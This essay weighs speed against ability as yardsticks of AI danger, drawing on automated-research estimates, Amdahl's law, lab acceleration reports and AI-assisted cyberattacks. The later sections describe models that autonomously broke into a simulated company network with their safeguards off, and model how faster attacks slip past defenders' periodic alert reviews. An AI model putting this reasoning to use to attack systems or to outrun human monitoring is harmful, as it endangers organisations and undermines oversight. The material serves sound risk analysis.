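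Whether an AI system or a person scores higher overall can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose the system scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 2 in vision, and the person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If mathematics counts for 60%, the system leads by 6.2 to 5.4. If vision counts for 60%, the person leads by 5.6 to 4.8. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have an uneven profile like this, which they call "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. They also warn against relying on IQ tests, because doing well on them may go with wider abilities in people but not in machines.

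Legg and Hutter's formula provides a set of weights, but they depend on the programming language used to define complexity. In the earlier example, the agent that did well in the simple environment scored 0.100 and the other scored 0.051. In a different language, the shortest program for the complicated environment might be 2 bits long and the one for the simple environment 8 bits. The first agent would then score 0.003 and the second 0.252. No language is obviously the right one, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

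Their argument about weighting abilities is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition than to a single intelligence score. If a system is better than people at everything, it scores higher whatever the weights, so nobody has to choose them. Bostrom requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", so the only things left to dispute are the exceptions and which domains are of interest. The argument is a much stronger objection to claims that an AI system with uneven abilities has reached human level or is twice as intelligent as a person.

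Measuring speed does not avoid the problem, even though seconds are the same for people and machines. A system's speed advantage also varies from task to task, as GPT-5's did, so someone would have to decide how much each task counts to summarise it as one multiple of human speed.

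## Whether speed tracks what makes AI dangerous

An AI system can become more dangerous without thinking any better than a person. Greater speed could increase the risk in these ways:

- Research: developers get more done each month, so more capable systems arrive sooner.
- Response time: people have less time to notice that something is going wrong and stop it.
- Volume: the system commits more ordinary harmful acts, such as break-ins by well-known methods.

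Other dangers depend on ability. A system that has no idea how to get into a well-defended network is no threat to it, however quickly it fails. If each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success about 10% of the time. A system a hundred times faster could make 1,000 attempts in the same period and would almost certainly succeed. If the chance is zero, extra attempts do not help. Speed therefore adds most to the danger from a system that already succeeds occasionally. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a system that fails because it lacks an idea will probably keep failing for the same reason.

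### A company with a week instead of a year

Faster research could turn speed into ability, because the researchers could use their extra time to build a better system. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, estimate the size of this effect by imagining three AI companies with the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
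|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody better than NormalCorp's median | A normal mix | All world-class |
| Chip-years per year of one person's work | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, so that they fit 50 years of work into one. The argument goes like this:

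1. SlowCorp would achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match it in a tenth of a year or less.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
3. Automation should therefore make research at least ten times as fast. Their best guess is 20 times.

Many people accept the first step but doubt the conclusion, because they expect a shortage of computing power to limit fast researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland answer with an argument from symmetry. Aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, and whose best researchers are only as good as our average ones, would see our ordinary companies much as we see AutomatedCorp. If they argued that faster researchers would hardly help, we would think they were wrong. Unless we have specific evidence that the benefits of speed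 run out at about the human level, we are no better placed than they are to make that argument.

Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp may not equal the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Extra staff bring diminishing returns, which is why SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. If output grows as staff^0.7 in a small company and staff^0.3 in a large one, both steps multiply it by about three. A week is also an awkward length of time for people because they need a while to get started. And losing its few best researchers may hurt a company more than gaining thousands like them would help it.

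Another objection is that research is like growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly increase it. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research depends so closely on the balance between staff and computing power, because the computing power used in AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million in 12 years and researchers kept finding ways to use it.

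Critics reply that this growth was gradual, so companies had time to adapt, whereas SlowCorp has had none. Many training runs take longer than a week, so it could not finish them however good its staff were. A fairer comparison would be with a company from a world where researchers had always been scarce and chips plentiful. Such a company would have automated its experiments long ago and learned to train models in a day. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This is a good objection to the figure of ten, but it does not show that the true figure is small.

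Critics also point out that a thousand groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. This duplication is a much bigger problem for a company with many copies of a researcher than for one with fast researchers. If output grew only as staff^0.4, having 50 times the staff would be worth about as much as making everyone five times faster, but AutomatedCorp's researchers would still be 50 times faster as well.

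### Work that AI cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight of them for thinking and programming and two for waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the eight months shrink to about two and a half days. The project then takes 2.08 months, which is 4.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the experiments would still take two months, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

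Once thinking is no longer the slow part of research, the speed of an AI model has little effect on the speed of research. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 would increase the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 4.98. Halving the wait for experiments, with s still at 100, would increase it to 9.3.

The law also shows how high p must be for Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses to hold. If researchers work 50 times as fast and nothing else changes, p must be about 92% for a tenfold overall speed-up and 97% for a twentyfold one. AutomatedCorp also has more and better staff, so a somewhat lower p could be enough. Researchers with plenty of time to think could also raise p by planning their experiments more carefully and running fewer of them.

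Some delays arise outside the laboratory. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. The internet contains much writing about negotiation or running a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares this to learning chess from the commentary instead of the games. He argues that simulations would not fill the gap, because developers could not tell whether success in a simulation was real. Some necessary information, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until someone offers them a choice. Reed himself spends weeks planning strategies for a complicated 12-hour board game, and they typically fail within minutes once he plays against other people.

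If Reed is right, an isolated laboratory could not quickly produce a system that is better than people at everything, however fast its AI researchers were. But a system does not need to be better at everything to be dangerous. Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text that models learn from is the work itself, and hacking involves a lot of programming. Companies could also let thousands of copies practise in real businesses at the same time. Reed finds his conclusion comforting and invites readers to discount the argument for that reason.

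### What the laboratories report

Companies have begun to publish estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of the whole process in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, since automating a few parts of a long process may hardly shorten it.

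The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this help to the company's faster launch schedule. These claims are hard to reconcile with the October finding. But that finding came from a formal assessment, which is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and a company can release models more often without doing its research any faster.

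OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, complete research tasks without human help. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column applies Amdahl's law to these rates, assuming that agents do their share instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace.

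| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October | Implied speed-up in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.5 times |

These speed-up estimates are probably too high, because people also have to check the agents' work and clear up after failures. But the calculation also leaves out the extra experiments agents can do that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

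Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. For a project split equally between the two, these rates imply a speed-up of 2.1 times. Perfect monitoring would raise that to 2.7, while raising the programming success rate to 79% instead would bring it to 4.8. The weakest skill therefore limits the speed-up most, and running the agents on faster chips would not improve that skill.

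OpenAI had earlier reported that its research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures only how long the agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

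The highest estimate of actual acceleration is for Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so by Amdahl's law it must have saved at least 42% of the time the work used to take.

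The estimate warrants caution because it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Test scores also have no natural unit, so a gain of 20 points is twice a gain of 10 only if every point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the best evidence, so readers cannot examine it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

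All these figures are far below Greenblatt and Lifland's tenfold to twentyfold speed-up, but they do not refute it, because the thought experiment is about AI researchers who match the best people at every part of the job, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the longer tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will keep taking over the parts of research it currently does badly.

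Fast research is more a warning about future systems than a danger in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Familiar attacks in greater numbers

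Computer crime shows how AI can do more harm without any new ideas. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine automated hacking tools, which security professionals designed to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

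Suppose one organisation in 1,000 has left an old weakness unrepaired. A criminal who can test 100 organisations a day will find a way into one about every ten days. With AI agents that test 10,000 a day, the same criminal will find a way into ten a day, which means 100 times as many victims with the same method and the same success rate.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. Ordinary precautions therefore still work, because an organisation that repairs its old weaknesses is safe from these particular attacks, however many a criminal can launch.

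### A network that an earlier model never broke into

A week after the NCSC's November report, the UK AI Security Institute published a very different result. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models tried to break into it. The times and costs are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

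| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models always got in, but the newer one was about 2.8 times as fast, and $10,000 would pay for about 60 of its attacks compared with 23 by the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, which is a more important difference that a comparison of speed would miss.

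It is less clear whether extra time would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. That suggests a new ability. But Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found smaller differences on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of the network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94%. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the figures were 100% and 85%.

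Small differences in success rate on each step can become a large difference over a whole attack. If an attack has 30 steps and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at 94% of steps will complete the attack about 16% of the time, and one that succeeds at 85% will complete it less than 1% of the time. Faster or cheaper attempts could eventually let the less reliable model succeed, but they would not help a model that lacked an idea it needed. The contrast between never and always succeeding, together with the new behaviour, makes a lack of ability the more likely explanation, but reliability may have contributed.

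The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The models' safeguards against misuse were also off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

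The NCSC responded with a post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is consistent with what it had said in November. The November report was about what criminals were already doing, often with cheap models, and that is mostly a problem of volume. The December test was about what the strongest models could do with their safeguards off, which is mostly a problem of ability.

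OpenAI's danger threshold is based on ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and work out how to exploit them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition sets no time limit, so a model that needed a month would still qualify. The AI Security Institute considers its results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both Astra models, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

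### Time to notice and respond

The absence of a security team matters because speed gives defenders fewer chances to intervene. Suppose that a team reviews its alerts every 12 hours and has a 50% chance of spotting an attack at each review. If an attack starts at a random moment, its chance of finishing unnoticed depends on how long it takes:

| Length of attack | Average number of reviews | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
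|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours | 3.6 | 9% |
| 15.4 hours | 1.3 | 43% |
| 5.3 hours | 0.4 | 78% |

In this example, the attacker gains a great deal from speed alone. The gain would be smaller if hurrying set off more alerts, and an attacker who could hide well would not need to hurry. Hiding is an ability, and the two models scored almost the same on Irregular's tests of it (52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol).

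The danger depends on the attacker's speed relative to the defender's. If the team reviewed its alerts every 90 minutes instead of every 12 hours, even the 5.3-hour attack would have only about a 9% chance of finishing unnoticed. Defenders can use AI to review alerts faster, but in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent fails, while a defender's agent could, for example, harm patients by wrongly shutting down a hospital's computers.

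AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. According to Horne, the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, repaired more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. However, organisations then have to install the repairs. Suppose that finding a flaw used to take both sides 30 days and now takes an hour, while installing the repair still takes 30 days. Defenders now need about 30 days instead of 60, while an attacker who can exploit the flaw at once needs only an hour.

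### Task length, cost and number of copies

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress that is expressed in hours, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of speed. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then records which tasks a model completes. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of this form:

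chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If β were 0.6, the model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about an hour and 35% of those that take ten hours.

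A model's time horizon does not depend on its own running time, so two models that complete the same tasks have the same time horizon even if one takes ten minutes per task and the other takes two days. The measure tracks how much work a system can do without supervision, which matters for automated research and multi-step attacks. But it relies on human working time, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty because five hours of routine programming counts the same as five hours of struggling towards a single insight.

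Cost per task is a better guide than speed to how many attacks criminals can attempt, because criminals have budgets. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the average cost of one success is c/q. A $50 attempt that works 1% of the time costs $5,000 per success, which is still cheap if victims pay large ransoms. Cost can also limit legitimate automated research, even when the agents are fast. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

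The number of copies also affects volume. If N copies each take T hours per attempt, then on average

successes per day = 24 × N × q / T

Doubling the number of copies of an AI increases the total work they can do as much as making each copy twice as fast. However, extra copies do not finish any one attack sooner unless they can divide the work.

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* says that running many fast copies of a model could lead to superintelligence even if no single model becomes more capable than people. 新智元 (2026), in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*, describes the report's example, in which the number of copies grows tenfold every year, from 1,000 to 100 million after five years. Together, they would count as a superintelligence if they shared what they learned and thought a hundred times as fast as people. Shane Legg led the work and Marcus Hutter took part, although thinking faster does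 not raise a system's score on their 2007 measure of intelligence.

These measures track different risks:

| Yardstick | Risk that it tracks best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy | People cannot respond in time | Whether the system can do the task at all |
| Time horizon | Long tasks without supervision, including automated research | Running speed and cost |
| Cost per success | A large volume of ordinary harm | How quickly each act happens |
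| Number of copies | A large volume of harm, or research that many can share | Work that must happen in sequence |
| Success at a task that earlier models always failed | New kinds of attack | How often anyone will use the ability |

A test of ability also stops being informative once models always pass it. Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive, said that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. METR has the same difficulty with research skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure. Until the institute builds a harder network, the only differences Zero Energy can show between models that always break in are how long they take and how much they cost.
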